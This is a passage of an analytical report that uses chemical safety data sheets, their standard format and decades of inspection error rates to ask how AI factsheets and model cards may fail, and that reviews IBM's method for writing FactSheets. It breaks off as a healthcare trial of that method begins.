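# Chemical safety data sheets as a guide to how AI factsheets may fail

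## What safety data sheets and AI factsheets are

A safety data sheet (SDS) is a document that a supplier must provide with a hazardous chemical. It covers the chemical's hazards, composition and safe handling under sixteen fixed headings. An AI factsheet is a document in which the supplier of an AI model or service records how it built, tested and deployed that product. Chemical suppliers have had to issue safety data sheets for decades, which has given inspectors and researchers time to find faults in them. AI factsheets are much newer, and the problems with safety data sheets may indicate how they will fail.

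### The chemical sheet, its writers and its readers

*Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), a review by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimated that American workplaces used some 650,000 hazardous chemical products. No agency could write a separate rule for each, so the law requires suppliers to pass on what they know in a safety data sheet. Employers then choose the gloves, the ventilation or a less dangerous substitute.

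The manufacturer or importer writes the sheet. In the European Union, the first company to supply a substance on the market prepares it, companies further down the supply chain also provide one, and each is responsible for the contents, according to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Safety Data Sheets*. In Australia, a company that only relabels a chemical with its own product name counts as a manufacturer and must prepare a sheet, according to Safe Work Australia's *Preparation of Safety Data Sheets for Hazardous Chemicals* (2016). The US rule sets no qualifications for the writer. OSHA observed in 2004 that large manufacturers often had expert staff for the work, while smaller ones hired consultants or did it themselves.

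The recipient is usually another business. According to *Safety data sheet*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), EU suppliers must provide the sheet free of charge, no later than the day they first supply the chemical. The employer must then keep it where workers can reach it without leaving their work area. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* allows either a binder or a computer. Safety engineers, doctors, fire departments and poison centres also use the sheet, and much of it is too technical for anyone but these specialists. The label and the employer's training are meant to inform workers directly. OSHA thought it difficult, if not impossible, to design one document that all these people could understand.

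The sixteen headings come from the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), a scheme that countries adopt into their own law.

| Heading | What the supplier enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Product name, recommended uses, supplier's address, emergency telephone number |
| 2. Hazard identification | Classification, label warnings, other hazards |
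| 3. Composition | Chemical identity; for a mixture, the hazardous ingredients and their concentrations |
| 4. First-aid measures | Treatment for each route of exposure, main symptoms |
| 5. Fire-fighting measures | Suitable and unsuitable extinguishing media, dangerous combustion products |
| 6. Accidental release measures | Protective equipment, containment and clean-up after a spill |
| 7. Handling and storage | Precautions, incompatible materials |
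| 8. Exposure controls and personal protection | Workplace exposure limits, ventilation, gloves and respirators |
| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Appearance, boiling point, flash point and other measurements |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Conditions and materials to avoid |
| 11. Toxicological information | Health effects and the data behind them |
| 12. Ecological information | Toxicity to wildlife, persistence, mobility in soil |
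| 13. Disposal considerations | Safe handling of waste and contaminated packaging |
| 14. Transport information | UN number, transport hazard class, packing group |
| 15. Regulatory information | Laws specific to the product |
| 16. Other information | Dates of preparation and revision |

In 2004 a hospital safety director told a US Senate subcommittee about a laboratory worker who tried to use the safety data sheet for xylene, a common solvent, in an emergency. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2012) reprints the testimony. Two gallons of xylene had spilled in the hospital's laboratory. The ventilation carried the vapour to the ceiling over the radiology department, and twelve employees went to the emergency room. The worker searched frantically through a binder for the xylene sheet and, once she found it, had difficulty locating the part about spills. She cleaned up with rags of a kind prone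 to spontaneous combustion, put them in a plastic bag and left the bag in the incinerator room. She did not know that xylene has a flash point (the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire) of 75 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 24 degrees Celsius.

In the current format, a sheet for xylene gives the flammability warning under heading 2, the clean-up method under heading 6, the flash point under heading 9, and advice on disposing of the rags under heading 13. An American supplier may omit the disposal advice, because OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)*, the part of the US rule that lists the contents, makes headings 12 to 15 optional. Other agencies handle those subjects. The hospital's sheets ran from one page to 65, and no American rule at the time fixed the order of their contents.

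A supplier does not need an answer for every item. Under the United Nations text, a sheet should include the minimum information "where applicable and available", where "available" means available to whoever prepares the sheet. If there is nothing to report for an item, the supplier must state that. The American rule does not require anyone to test a chemical, and the supplier works from existing evidence. A sheet can therefore comply fully with the law and still reflect very little knowledge. This is most likely for mixtures, which make up most of the products on the market and which, OSHA noted, companies test less often than single chemicals.

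### Who decides that a chemical is hazardous

The rest of the sheet depends on the classification under heading 2. The GHS divides hazards into classes, such as flammable liquids or carcinogenicity, and most classes into categories of severity. Carcinogenicity, for instance, has one category for known or presumed human carcinogens and another for suspected ones. Once the supplier has chosen a category, the GHS specifies a signal word ("Danger" or "Warning"), usually a pictogram, and a hazard statement (H-statement), which is a standard phrase with a code, such as H335 for respiratory irritation. The supplier has almost no discretion beyond the choice of category, and a supplier who overlooks a hazard at that point will also omit the corresponding warnings.

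In the United States the manufacturer or importer makes this choice for every chemical, from the available data. In Europe such a judgement is called self-classification. EU law also fixes certain hazards in advance for a list of substances, and every supplier must use these harmonised classifications. The entry for xylene has covered its flammability, the harm it does through the skin and by inhalation, and skin irritation. The supplier then decides whether to add H335. An inspector can establish that a xylene sheet wrongly omits a harmonised hazard by checking the list. If two companies differ over a self-classified hazard, the inspector has to go back to the data, and may find that both judged reasonably.

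### From voluntary sheets to a common format

Chemical companies began issuing modern safety data sheets in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly voluntarily and each in its own layout. OSHA made the sheets compulsory with the Hazard Communication Standard of 25 November 1983, at first only for manufacturing. It extended the rule to all industries in 1987 and enforced it fully from March 1989. The rule specified what a sheet had to contain but not the order or wording, because companies that already had sheets did not want to redo them. OSHA offered a voluntary two-page form in 1985. The chemical manufacturers' association later led work on a sixteen-section format, which became a voluntary American standard. The International Labour Organization and the EU both adopted versions of it, and the GHS later adopted the sixteen headings with slight changes.

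Countries also classified hazards differently. A chemical could count as flammable or carcinogenic in one country and not in another, so a company that sold it in both needed two sheets. In 1992 a United Nations conference called for a single system by 2000. A UN committee approved the GHS in December 2002, and the UN published it in 2003. It has no legal force of its own, and governments may adopt only some parts. The UN revises it about every two years. The eleventh revised edition came out in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025).

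The EU adopted the GHS through two regulations. The first, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, dates from 18 December 2006. Article 31, which opens its *Title IV Information in the Supply Chain*, requires suppliers of hazardous chemicals to provide a sheet, and Annex II prescribes its contents. The second, the CLP Regulation (No 1272/2008, on classification, labelling and packaging), dates from 16 December 2008 and came into force on 20 January 2009. It brought the GHS criteria into EU law and contains the harmonised classifications, so it determines which chemicals are hazardous and therefore need a sheet under REACH. The EU replaced Annex II in stages as CLP took effect, and the British Chemical Industries Association had to issue a guide explaining the process to its members.

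The United States followed on 26 March 2012, when OSHA rewrote its standard to match the third revision of the GHS. The rule required new American sheets to use the common format from 1 June 2015 (OSHA, *Hazard Communication Safety Data Sheets*).

These dates affect how strong the chemical record is as evidence. The GHS was a response to faults in earlier sheets, so a study of American sheets from 1990 describes a system that regulators have since replaced, partly because of such studies. If suppliers in that study used different words for the same hazard, or put first-aid advice in different places, those are faults the GHS was meant to fix. A fault that also appears in sheets written after the reform is much stronger evidence, because it persisted despite a standard format and standard phrases. The reform took effect in different years in different places. In Europe, which already had a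 sixteen-section format, it changed the criteria and the warnings more than the layout.

The reason given for the GHS in the United Nations text is that differences between countries burdened trade and states that had no system. Correcting false information was not its main purpose, but American officials hoped it would help. By 2004 OSHA had seen several studies that found errors in safety data sheets, and it described the GHS as a possible long-term solution to problems with their quality as well as their layout. In the 2012 rule, however, OSHA conceded that a standard format does not directly address accuracy. It expected an indirect benefit, because missing items would be easier to notice and a reviewer could more easily compare one sheet with another or with a reference work. This does not imply that the errors found before 2012 had disappeared by 2015.

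### The AI factsheet

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposed a corresponding document for AI services. These are functions, such as speech transcription, that a customer calls over the internet without seeing how they work. The supplier of each service would fill in a FactSheet covering the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, how the supplier created and trained it, the scenarios the supplier tested it on, and the tasks nobody should use it for. The paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first. IBM later added a seven-step method for producing them.

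Arnold and colleagues modelled AI factsheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's own written assurance that a product meets a standard or technical regulation. These declarations are common in industries such as telecommunications and transport. They are often voluntary, and the supplier does the testing itself, whereas a certificate requires an outside body. Arnold and colleagues also surveyed how other fields create trust: consumer products, corporate bonds and share prospectuses, software, environmental impact statements, and research on human subjects. The survey does not discuss safety data sheets. The comparison with chemicals came later, so Arnold and colleagues are not responsible for its weaknesses.

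The comparison is still useful because a declaration of conformity requires a standard, and in 2018 AI services had none. Arnold and colleagues pointed out that developers had no agreed measures of error or ways to estimate them, even within one field of application. They did not want suppliers to choose these themselves, since a supplier might pick conditions that made its service look good. Until there is a standard, a supplier is in nearly the same position as a chemical company writing a safety data sheet, because it can only describe its product, the product's limits and the necessary precautions to a customer who knows less about it.

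In this report, "AI factsheet", without capitals, covers three kinds of document. A FactSheet is a supplier's record of how it built, tested and deployed a model or service. The 2018 proposal applied it to the finished service, which may contain many models. A model card is a short description of a single model's use, performance and limits. Mitchell and others proposed model cards soon after the FactSheet paper first appeared, and they are the usual form on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A system card is a much longer report that a large AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic publishes with a new model, mainly about the model's abilities and safety tests.

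### When a failure transfers

Safety data sheets and AI factsheets both have fixed headings, a supplier as author and a reader who can seldom check the contents. These similarities alone do not show that they fail in the same way. A failure of safety data sheets transfers to AI factsheets if its cause is present in AI documentation and its effect has been observed there.

At Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, water apparently got into a blender full of water-reactive chemicals. Those who planned the emergency response relied solely on the data sheets, which conflicted. The sheet for one ingredient recommended copious water against fire, the sheet for another ruled water out, and the sheet for the finished product recommended a water spray. The mixture ignited during an attempt to unload the blender, destroying the plant and killing five workers. OSHA afterwards warned employers that the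 sheets for raw materials may not cover every hazard that arises when they are mixed. The sheets can miss these hazards because each supplier describes an ingredient by itself, while the user combines several.

That cause is clearly present in AI. Arnold and colleagues describe services assembled from several models and warn that a system made of safe components may be unsafe, but they report no accident. It is reasonable to predict that the Lodi failure will transfer to AI, but showing that it does would require a case in which people combined AI components, relied on the separate document for each, and had an accident caused by something that none of the documents covered.

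An empty section in a model card looks just like an empty section in a safety data sheet, but the causes may differ. The chemical supplier may have left a gap because the law required a sheet and the data did not exist, while the AI developer may have left one because nobody required anything. A regulator who treated these as the same failure would probably choose the wrong remedy for one of them.

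## How often safety data sheets have been wrong

A safety data sheet can be incomplete, non-compliant or inaccurate. It is complete if the supplier has written something under every heading that needs an entry, compliant if the entries have the content and form the law requires, and accurate if the entries are true of the product supplied.

Xylene has a flash point of about 24 degrees Celsius. If a supplier leaves the flash point line blank, the sheet is incomplete. If the supplier writes "flammable", the entry does not comply, because the rule requires a temperature. If the supplier transposes the digits and writes 42 degrees, the entry has the right form but is false, and a reader might conclude that the vapour cannot catch fire in a workshop at 30 degrees. The false entry also breaks the law, but an inspector who has only the sheet will probably pass it. Radnoff (2013), in *Accuracy of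 Reported Flash Point Values on Material Safety Data Sheets*, studied errors in this entry and their effect on how suppliers classify a product.

People who quote error rates for safety data sheets often don't say which of these tests the auditors applied, though the meaning of the rate depends on it.

### Audits before the common format

The quality of the sheets had become a political question in the United States by 1991. At the request of two committee chairmen, GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, wrote *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991), which covered the accuracy and clarity of material safety data sheets (MSDSs, the older name) and employers' compliance with the standard.

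Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995) measured accuracy more directly by having an industrial hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposures) and an occupational physician compare each of 150 sheets with standard reference works. Only 37% of the sheets were accurate on health effects. Slightly less than half were accurate on protective equipment, and about the same share were accurate on exposure limits. The sheets did best on first aid, with most giving adequate advice.

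The errors in exposure limits are the hardest to excuse, because the supplier only has to look up a published number. Some of the errors in health effects may have been differences of judgement, since toxicologists disagree about those effects.

The 37% figure may overstate how accurate the sheets are. Reviewers who work from reference books can check the information about the ingredients a sheet lists, but they will probably not notice an ingredient that it leaves out. To find a missing ingredient, someone has to analyse the product or know its recipe. In Canada, Welsh, Lamesse and Karpinski (2000) examined this problem in *The verification of hazardous ingredients disclosures in selected material safety data sheets*, as part of a continuing audit of products in federally regulated workplaces.

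Nicol and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research in *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*. They found 280 articles and kept the 24 that met their criteria, including laboratory analyses, site audits, surveys and qualitative studies. Most of the accuracy studies found sheets that did not cover all the chemicals present. The missing chemicals included known carcinogens and serious sensitisers (substances that can cause an allergy). The studies used such different methods, over more than fifteen years, that an average error rate would mean little. Their agreement is more informative, because a fault in one study's method is unlikely to explain it.

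Nicol and colleagues also asked whether workers understood and used the sheets. Poor presentation and complex language were consistently associated with poor understanding. Researchers who had studied awareness and use found too little of both. Even an accurate sheet does not help a worker who cannot follow it or does not know it exists, and the error rates in this section do not measure that kind of failure. Nicol and colleagues ended their review by urging governments to reconsider how suppliers write the sheets and how regulators monitor them.

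By then American officials had also received letters of complaint about the accuracy of manufacturers' sheets, and these led the Secretary of Labor to order the review that OSHA published in 2004. Europe moved to the GHS before the United States did, and its inspectors have since checked thousands of safety data sheets.

### The first European inspections

The Enforcement Forum of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinates the work of national inspectorates and runs Europe-wide inspection projects called REACH-EN-FORCE (REF). ECHA's *Final report of the first coordinated REACH enforcement project* (2011) covers REF-1, which the Forum agreed to start at the beginning of 2009. Inspectors visited manufacturers and importers, mainly to check whether they had registered their substances and passed information on to customers. The required sheets were available at 87% of the companies, and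 81% met the rules on the national language and the sixteen headings. These figures measure only availability and form, so a company could pass both checks with sheets full of errors.

In REF-2, inspectors examined the content of the sheets. Between May 2011 and March 2012, they visited 1,181 companies in 29 countries, most of them formulators, which mix substances into products such as paints and detergents. ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) records checks on 4,496 sheets at 1,112 of these companies. Nearly four in five sheets were for mixtures. Availability had risen to 97%, and 86% of the companies fully met the requirements for language and headings.

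Checking all sixteen headings would have taken too long, so the inspectors used a list of points for five of them.

| Heading | What inspectors looked for | Sheets checked | Sheets at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Product name, uses, supplier's details, emergency telephone number | 4,205 | 474 (11%) |
| 2. Hazard identification | Classification, most important harmful effects | 4,313 | 552 (13%) |
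| 3. Composition | Substances, their concentration ranges, classification and registration numbers | 4,143 | 574 (14%) |
| 8. Exposure controls and personal protection | Exposure limits; suitable protection for lungs, hands, eyes and skin | 3,760 | 671 (18%) |
| 15. Regulatory information | European and national laws that apply to the product | 4,063 | 483 (12%) |

Heading 8 had the highest fault rate, and its requirements were unusually specific. For gloves, the supplier had to state the material and the breakthrough time, which is how long the chemical takes to get through the glove. An entry that read only "Wear suitable gloves" would not meet the rule.

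The best-known result of REF-2 is a figure of 52%, but sources disagree about whether it refers to sheets or companies. In *Learning from enforcement on the supply chain and extended Safety Data Sheet*, a presentation to an ECHA workshop, Suleiman (2019) reported that 52% of 4,500 sheets had deficiencies. An earlier ECHA press release (2012) reported that 52% of companies had non-compliant sheets. The final report applies the figure to sheets in its summary and to companies in its chapter on violations.

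ECHA's figure of about one half is a share of companies, not of safety data sheets. The chapter on violations reports 580 cases of deficient information among 1,112 companies, or 52%. ECHA writes elsewhere that every second sheet was defective, but the accompanying diagram has a base of 1,105, which must be a number of companies because inspectors checked four times as many sheets.

The report does not count the sheets that had at least one fault, but the table shows that their share lies between 15% and 61%. Under heading 8 alone, 671 sheets had faults, or 15% of the total. There were 2,754 faults under the five headings together, so 61% of the sheets were faulty if none had more than one fault. If faults under one heading were unrelated to faults under the others, the share would by coincidence be 52%, which makes the misreading look more plausible than it is. But a supplier who is careless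 about one heading is probably careless about others, so the faults would fall on fewer sheets and the share would be lower.

Inspectors found deficient sheets at 52% of small and medium-sized companies and 51% of larger ones, so company size made little difference. They judged that 68% of the companies had the staff and systems to prepare sheets in-house, and another 19% paid outside contractors to do it. A lack of expertise is therefore unlikely to explain all the faults, unless the inspectors were too generous in judging expertise.

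REF-2 also provides some European evidence on use. Workers had access to the relevant information on paper at 93% of the companies where inspectors asked, but the rate fell to 79% when inspectors looked at whether workers could reach it in practice. The project's instructions advised against making workers search suppliers' websites or CDs in an emergency, which is the electronic equivalent of the binder in the xylene spill. Inspectors confirmed that 69% of 664 companies were following the safety measures recommended in the sheets, though some of the others were still within a transitional period. According to Warmington (2025), in *REF-15 will focus on enforcement*, inspectors will return to the subject in REF-15 and plan visits for 2027 and a report for 2028.

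### The 2023 inspections

New European requirements for the contents of safety data sheets became binding in 2023. Throughout that year, inspectors in 28 countries checked whether suppliers had met them, as part of a project called REF-11. The inspectors checked 2,528 sheets, 63% of them from small and medium-sized companies, according to *La centralità della SDS nella valutazione preliminare del rischio chimico*, a presentation from Italy's national health institute (Marcello, 2025).

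The inspectors found 35% of the sheets non-compliant, by the project's broadest measure. This figure includes both sheets with inadequate contents and cases in which the supplier provided no sheet (ECHA's announcement, reprinted by Textination, 2024). Suppliers failed to provide a sheet in only about 4% of cases, so most of the non-compliance came from inadequate contents.

Suleiman, who chaired the project's working group, and Maciej Baranski of ECHA broke the figure down on ECHA's podcast. In the completeness check, inspectors looked for missing items and empty spaces, and found that 13% of the sheets lacked some of the required elements and subsections. In the quality check, they assessed whether the information was correct and consistent, and found something they considered incorrect or implausible in 27% of the sheets. Some sheets evidently failed both checks, because the two rates add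 up to more than the overall 35%.

Another 18% lacked exposure scenarios where the law required them. These annexes describe safe conditions for each use, and a sheet that includes them is called an extended safety data sheet. The Forum had devoted an earlier project, REF-5, to extended sheets.

Compliance was worst for new requirements. Of the sheets that had to give information on nanoforms (forms of a substance made of extremely small particles), 67% gave too little or none. The rate was 48% for endocrine disruption (interference with hormones). Marcello adds that 35% of the sheets lacked a required estimate of acute toxicity for an ingredient. These rates cover only the products to which each requirement applies, so they can be much higher than the 13% for missing elements overall.

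Safety data sheets also failed to meet older requirements. The most frequent fault under heading 2 was an incorrect or incomplete classification. Inspectors found wrong classifications for ingredients under heading 3, and missing exposure limits and inadequate advice on protective equipment under heading 8. Kolp, Williams and Burtan had found errors in exposure limits and protective equipment nearly thirty years earlier.

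### Why 52% and 35% do not make a trend

ECHA compared the 35% with the 52% from REF-2 and with 48% from a project that CLEEN, a network of European inspectorates, had run about twenty years before. Baranski called the improvement visible. Suleiman agreed that the trend was positive but advised caution about the comparison, because the projects had looked at different aspects of the sheets and the law had changed. Neither mentioned that the 52% is a share of companies while the 35% is a share of sheets, which also makes the figures harder to compare.

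The share of companies with at least one faulty sheet can be much higher than the share of sheets that are faulty. Suppose that 35% of sheets are faulty, that the faults fall at random, and that an inspector checks four sheets at each company. The inspector will then find at least one faulty sheet at 82% of the companies. One company's sheets tend to share their faults, so the real figure would be lower, but a rate of 35% for sheets still need not be better than a rate of 52% for companies. REF-2's rate for sheets, between 15% and 61%, could have been well below REF-11's or well above it.

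The kinds of company inspected also differed between REF-2 and REF-11. In REF-2, inspectors checked sheets for products that the company had formulated, manufactured or imported itself. In REF-11, the largest group of sheets, 1,006, came from distributors, who usually pass on a sheet that another company wrote. Another 714 came from manufacturers, 664 from formulators and other industrial users, and 114 from importers. A change in the overall rate could reflect this difference in companies.

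The definition of a fault also changed, which probably made REF-11 the harder test. REF-2 covered five headings when up to three versions of the European format could be valid at once. REF-11 covered more of the sheet and added requirements that had only just become binding. Its 35% also includes sheets that suppliers never provided, which REF-2 counted separately. If the REF-11 inspectors had applied the 2011 rules to the same five headings, they would presumably have found fewer faults. The improvement may therefore be real, and perhaps larger than it looks, but the published percentages are not enough to establish it.

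The inspectors also did not draw random samples. Germany carried out 228 of the REF-2 inspections and Spain 161, together a third of the total, while the United Kingdom carried out 20. ECHA called the sample representative because of the number of inspections and the amount of data, but a large sample reduces only random error, not bias in which companies the inspectors choose. The later *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) and *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019), on the classification of mixtures, both carry a warning that the results are "not necessarily representative" of the European market.

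The choice of companies to inspect can push the rate up. After REF-2, its working group suggested basing future projects on major risks and the likelihood of non-compliance. This uses inspectors' time well, since visits do more good at careless suppliers, but the rate among inspected suppliers will then tend to be higher than the rate in the market.

Differences between countries add to the uncertainty. Marcello reports that 50% of the sheets in the Italian part of REF-11 were non-compliant, against 35% for the whole project. Italian suppliers may write worse sheets, or Italian inspectors may be stricter or better at finding bad ones. Either way, the European figure depends partly on how many inspections each country contributes. Some studies are also small. Hidayat and colleagues examined 42 sheets in Indonesia, and even a random sample of that size can have a margin of error of about 15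 percentage points in each direction.

### What the common format improved

The evidence of improvement is strongest for completeness. Between REF-1 and REF-2, the share of companies with the required sheets rose from 87% to 97%, and the share that met the rules on language and headings rose from 81% to 86%. In REF-11, suppliers provided the sheet in 96% of cases, only 5% of the sheets were in the wrong language, and 87% had all the required elements, even though the list of elements had grown. OSHA had expected roughly this benefit from a standard format.

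The format was only part of the reason the sheets improved. Europe had a sixteen-section sheet before the GHS, and companies were also getting used to REACH and to inspections. Suleiman attributed the progress mostly to REACH's harmonised requirements, along with industry's efforts and continued enforcement. No country tried the format without inspections, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

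It is harder to tell whether compliance improved, because the series from 48% to 52% to 35% is inconclusive for the reasons above. Inspectors who have followed the sheets for years believe the sheets have improved, but about a third still failed in 2023.

There is hardly any evidence that accuracy has improved, because few people have measured it. European inspectors can catch errors visible on the sheet, such as a classification that contradicts the list of ingredients or a harmonised classification that the supplier has ignored, but they do not normally analyse the product. In REF-2 they asked whether companies had a procedure to keep the composition on the sheet in line with that of the product. Of 965 companies, 119 had none, and those that had one could still have issued incorrect sheets.

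Comparing a safety data sheet with another document about the same mixture is a slightly stronger check. In 222 of 938 REF-2 inspections, or 24%, the label did not properly match the sheet. Companies must also send details of many hazardous mixtures to poison centres, which advise doctors in an emergency. ECHA's *Forum report of the pilot project on the enforcement of the notifications* (2026) found that these details did not match the sheet for 17% of the 1,597 mixtures checked in 18 countries, most often on ingredients and toxicity. A contradiction means that at least one of the documents is wrong, but these checks give only a minimum for the number of errors, because documents that agree may both be wrong, particularly if the company produced them from the same data.

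None of the European projects repeated the test that Kolp, Williams and Burtan had applied, so the error rates are not directly comparable. The best substitute is the kinds of error that inspectors reported in 2023. Wrong classifications were still the most common fault under heading 2, even though the GHS had supplied a single set of criteria and European law had fixed many of the classifications. If the common format had made the sheets accurate, these errors should have become rare. Baranski listed classification, composition and exposure controls as problems that inspectors had been finding for decades.

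### Which of these rates could serve as a forecast for AI

The 37% from Kolp, Williams and Burtan is the closest counterpart to an accuracy rate for AI factsheets. The sheets in their study came from a period when American suppliers chose their own order and wording, as many AI developers do, and the reviewers were outsiders who judged the contents as well as the form. This figure is a reason to expect that many AI factsheets will be wrong about the harm their products can do.

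The 37% figure is still not a sound prediction of how many AI factsheets will be accurate. The law required chemical suppliers to issue their sheets, whereas a developer who publishes a factsheet voluntarily may be more careful than average, or may just have more to advertise. The reviewers also had reference works on the effects of known chemicals. Usually no such work exists for a new AI model, and in 2018 Arnold and colleagues found no agreed measure of error either. Reviewers who used different standards of correctness would get different accuracy rates from the same documents.

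The REF-11 results for nanoforms and endocrine disruption come from the first year in which suppliers were legally required to provide this information. A government that adds a compulsory heading to AI factsheets should likewise expect many suppliers to leave it empty or inadequate at first, even if they fill in the older headings. The figures of 67% and 48% can't be applied directly to AI factsheets because they depend on how many products contain nanoforms or endocrine disruptors, how easily suppliers can get the data from companies further up the supply chain, and how much notice the law gave them.

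The 52% and 35% figures are poor forecasts for AI factsheets, although they are the ones people are most likely to quote. They measure non-compliance with particular European rules, and an AI factsheet can't be non-compliant where no law prescribes its contents. The high availability rates, 97% and 96%, are no better a guide to voluntary documents, because the chemical suppliers had a legal duty and knew that an inspector might visit.

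REF-2 found a difference of only one percentage point in quality between the safety data sheets of large and small European chemical companies. Large AI companies may likewise not produce much better factsheets than small ones, even though they have lawyers and technical writers. But size may matter more in AI, where developers range from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars to students who upload a model in an evening. To find out, somebody would have to measure how accurate the factsheets are. An auditor can count the empty headings in a thousand model cards with a short program, but checking whether the filled ones are true would mean obtaining the models and running the tests again.

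## How the FactSheets method is meant to produce good documentation

Arnold and colleagues described in 2018 what a FactSheet should contain. Collecting that information from the people who have it, in a form others can use, proved to be a separate problem.

*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with six data scientists and two sessions in which developers documented their own models. The nine developers in the first session received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and wrote their own for an imagined marketplace where strangers would choose between models. Six returned for the second session and answered only ten questions. They liked the shorter form but still found the task difficult and slow.

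Some developers had forgotten what they had done. One FactSheet had to describe how a data scientist had transformed the training data. The data set was small, with 1,000 rows and 25 columns, 12 of which remained after the transformation, and the data scientist was still available to help. Even so, recovering the details took several hours over two days, until someone found the notebook containing the transformation code.

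When asked about bias, most developers assumed it would not be an issue for their model and answered that the question did not apply, even where the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it might. Hind and colleagues thought this was because the developers did not know how bias could arise in their work. Developers also worried about revealing trade secrets, or facts that would reflect badly on their data or tests.

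The developers also had trouble guessing what readers needed. They knew their models so well that they left out things a newcomer wouldn't know. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions, both in fields where the writers knew their readers. In human resources, a fixed group of managers reviewed the models that recommended salaries. In financial services, special teams wrote about 100 pages per model for regulators whose criteria they knew.

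### The seven steps

In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that begins by finding out what readers need, an idea they took from user-centred design. They had already made FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, including ones for translation, weather forecasting and crop yields. A "FactSheets team" inside the company runs the process. Richards and colleagues explain it with two invented employees: Priya, a data scientist who has built a model, and Carmen, a validator who must assess it before the company deploys it.

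The team begins by asking what Carmen does now, which decisions she will base on the FactSheet, and how much she knows about data science, the algorithm and the field where it is used. It then lists the information she needs. Without this step, Priya would probably write for someone like herself, and Carmen would get a document that assumes too much knowledge and leaves out what she needs for her decision.

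In the second step, the team asks Priya what information she can supply. The best questions are about a particular model, such as her latest or most difficult one, and what she did to it that nobody else knows. The team also separates facts that software can record from those only a person can supply. This step helps the team avoid creating a form that requires information nobody kept, and it lets the company start recording details before Priya forgets them.

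The team then writes a FactSheet template, the set of questions that each FactSheet of that kind will answer. It words each question to get a brief, relevant answer from Priya, and decides whether she needs a hint or a sample answer. It also considers whether legal or commercial concerns affect any of the answers. The team should avoid vague questions because they are likely to get vague answers or none.

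In the fourth step, the team tests the template by filling it in themselves, because a question can look clear on an empty form and still be impossible to answer. They then read the result as Carmen would, looking for jargon and missing details.

In the fifth step, the people who did the work replace the team's draft with real answers. Priya writes about training and testing, the validator about validation, and the engineer who runs the model about deployment, so that no one has to guess what a colleague did. Richards and colleagues found that the template usually changes at this stage, as sections grow, shrink or disappear.

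Carmen then goes through the finished FactSheet item by item, imagining that she is using it for her job. She tells the team what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, ranks the items by importance, and comments separately on the presentation. If the FactSheet has several kinds of reader, the team repeats the exercise with each. This sixth step should show the team whether a FactSheet they are satisfied with helps its readers.

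In the last step, the team makes templates for other readers, such as regulators, review boards or sales staff, so that each audience gets a document written for it. The team also revises existing templates when the business or the technology changes, so that they still fit the models.

Richards and colleagues recommend starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role. They concede that one employee working alone could write a template faster, but they think this would later lead to repeated requests for missing information and to tests based on wrong assumptions.

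These safeguards concern whether a FactSheet is useful, and no step requires anyone to check whether it is true. If Priya types an accuracy of 91% where her test gave 71%, Carmen may still find the figure clear, relevant and well placed. She might discover the error when she tests the model herself, but a customer who has only the FactSheet would not, just as a buyer would not notice that a supplier had transposed the digits of a flash point. Hind and colleagues had left open whether a company's own report was enough or an outside body should validate it.

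### Why the method has no single template

Richards and colleagues mainly argue that "one size does not fit all". A validator may need details of data cleaning and measures of bias, a business owner wants to know whether the model meets the company's needs, and a regulator looks for compliance with established practice. The content also depends on the product and the industry. A start-up that sells a tool for judging the mood of a text may need to state little more than the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, while a FactSheet in a regulated industry may exceed a hundred pages.

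The main example is a ten-question template for the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's public catalogue of open-source models. The reader is a developer looking for a model to build into a larger service.

| Questions | What the supplier describes | What the developer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The model's purpose and the domain it was designed for | Whether the model suits the planned service |
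| 3 | Training data | What data retraining would require |
| 4 | The model itself, with references to papers | How it works, if that matters |
| 5 | Inputs and outputs | How much work it will take to connect the model |
| 6 and 7 | Accuracy, bias, robustness (resistance to manipulated inputs) and domain shift (the effect of unfamiliar data); the test data | How well the model is likely to perform |
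| 8 and 9 | Conditions in which it does well and badly | Whether those conditions match the planned use |
| 10 | Whether users can get an explanation of its decisions | Whether the service can explain its results |

Richards and colleagues then imagine that the developer chooses a catalogue model that finds objects in pictures and builds it into a service that sorts residents' photographs of damaged property and sends out repair crews. The city's ethics board has to approve the service, and most of its questions are different. It asks whether someone could trace a photograph to the phone's owner, whether the service complies with European data protection law, and whether richer, less crowded districts will get their repairs first if crowded streets make damage harder to recognise. The catalogue FactSheet does not cover these questions because its writer could not have known about the photographs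 or the repair crews.

This example supports a weaker claim than the one in the slogan. The ethics board has different concerns from other readers, but it is also looking at a different product, because the developer has turned a general model into a service that handles personal data. One template for models and another for services might meet much of the need, without a new template for every audience.

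The ten questions also weren't developed quite as the method prescribes. They are almost the same as the ten that Hind and colleagues used in their second session. The researchers had chosen those because they recurred in the first session, where developers wrote about their own models. The template for catalogue readers therefore draws a good deal on what producers had written, although Hind and colleagues had also asked data scientists how they would use a FactSheet.

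Many of the people Hind and colleagues worked with wanted to compare one FactSheet with another, which is harder if tailoring makes the templates differ. Chemical regulators faced the same conflict between tailoring and comparison, and chose a common format.

### The trial in healthcare

Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, tested the method with an organisation that builds AI for healthcare. Over three months its staff worked on FactSheets for four models:

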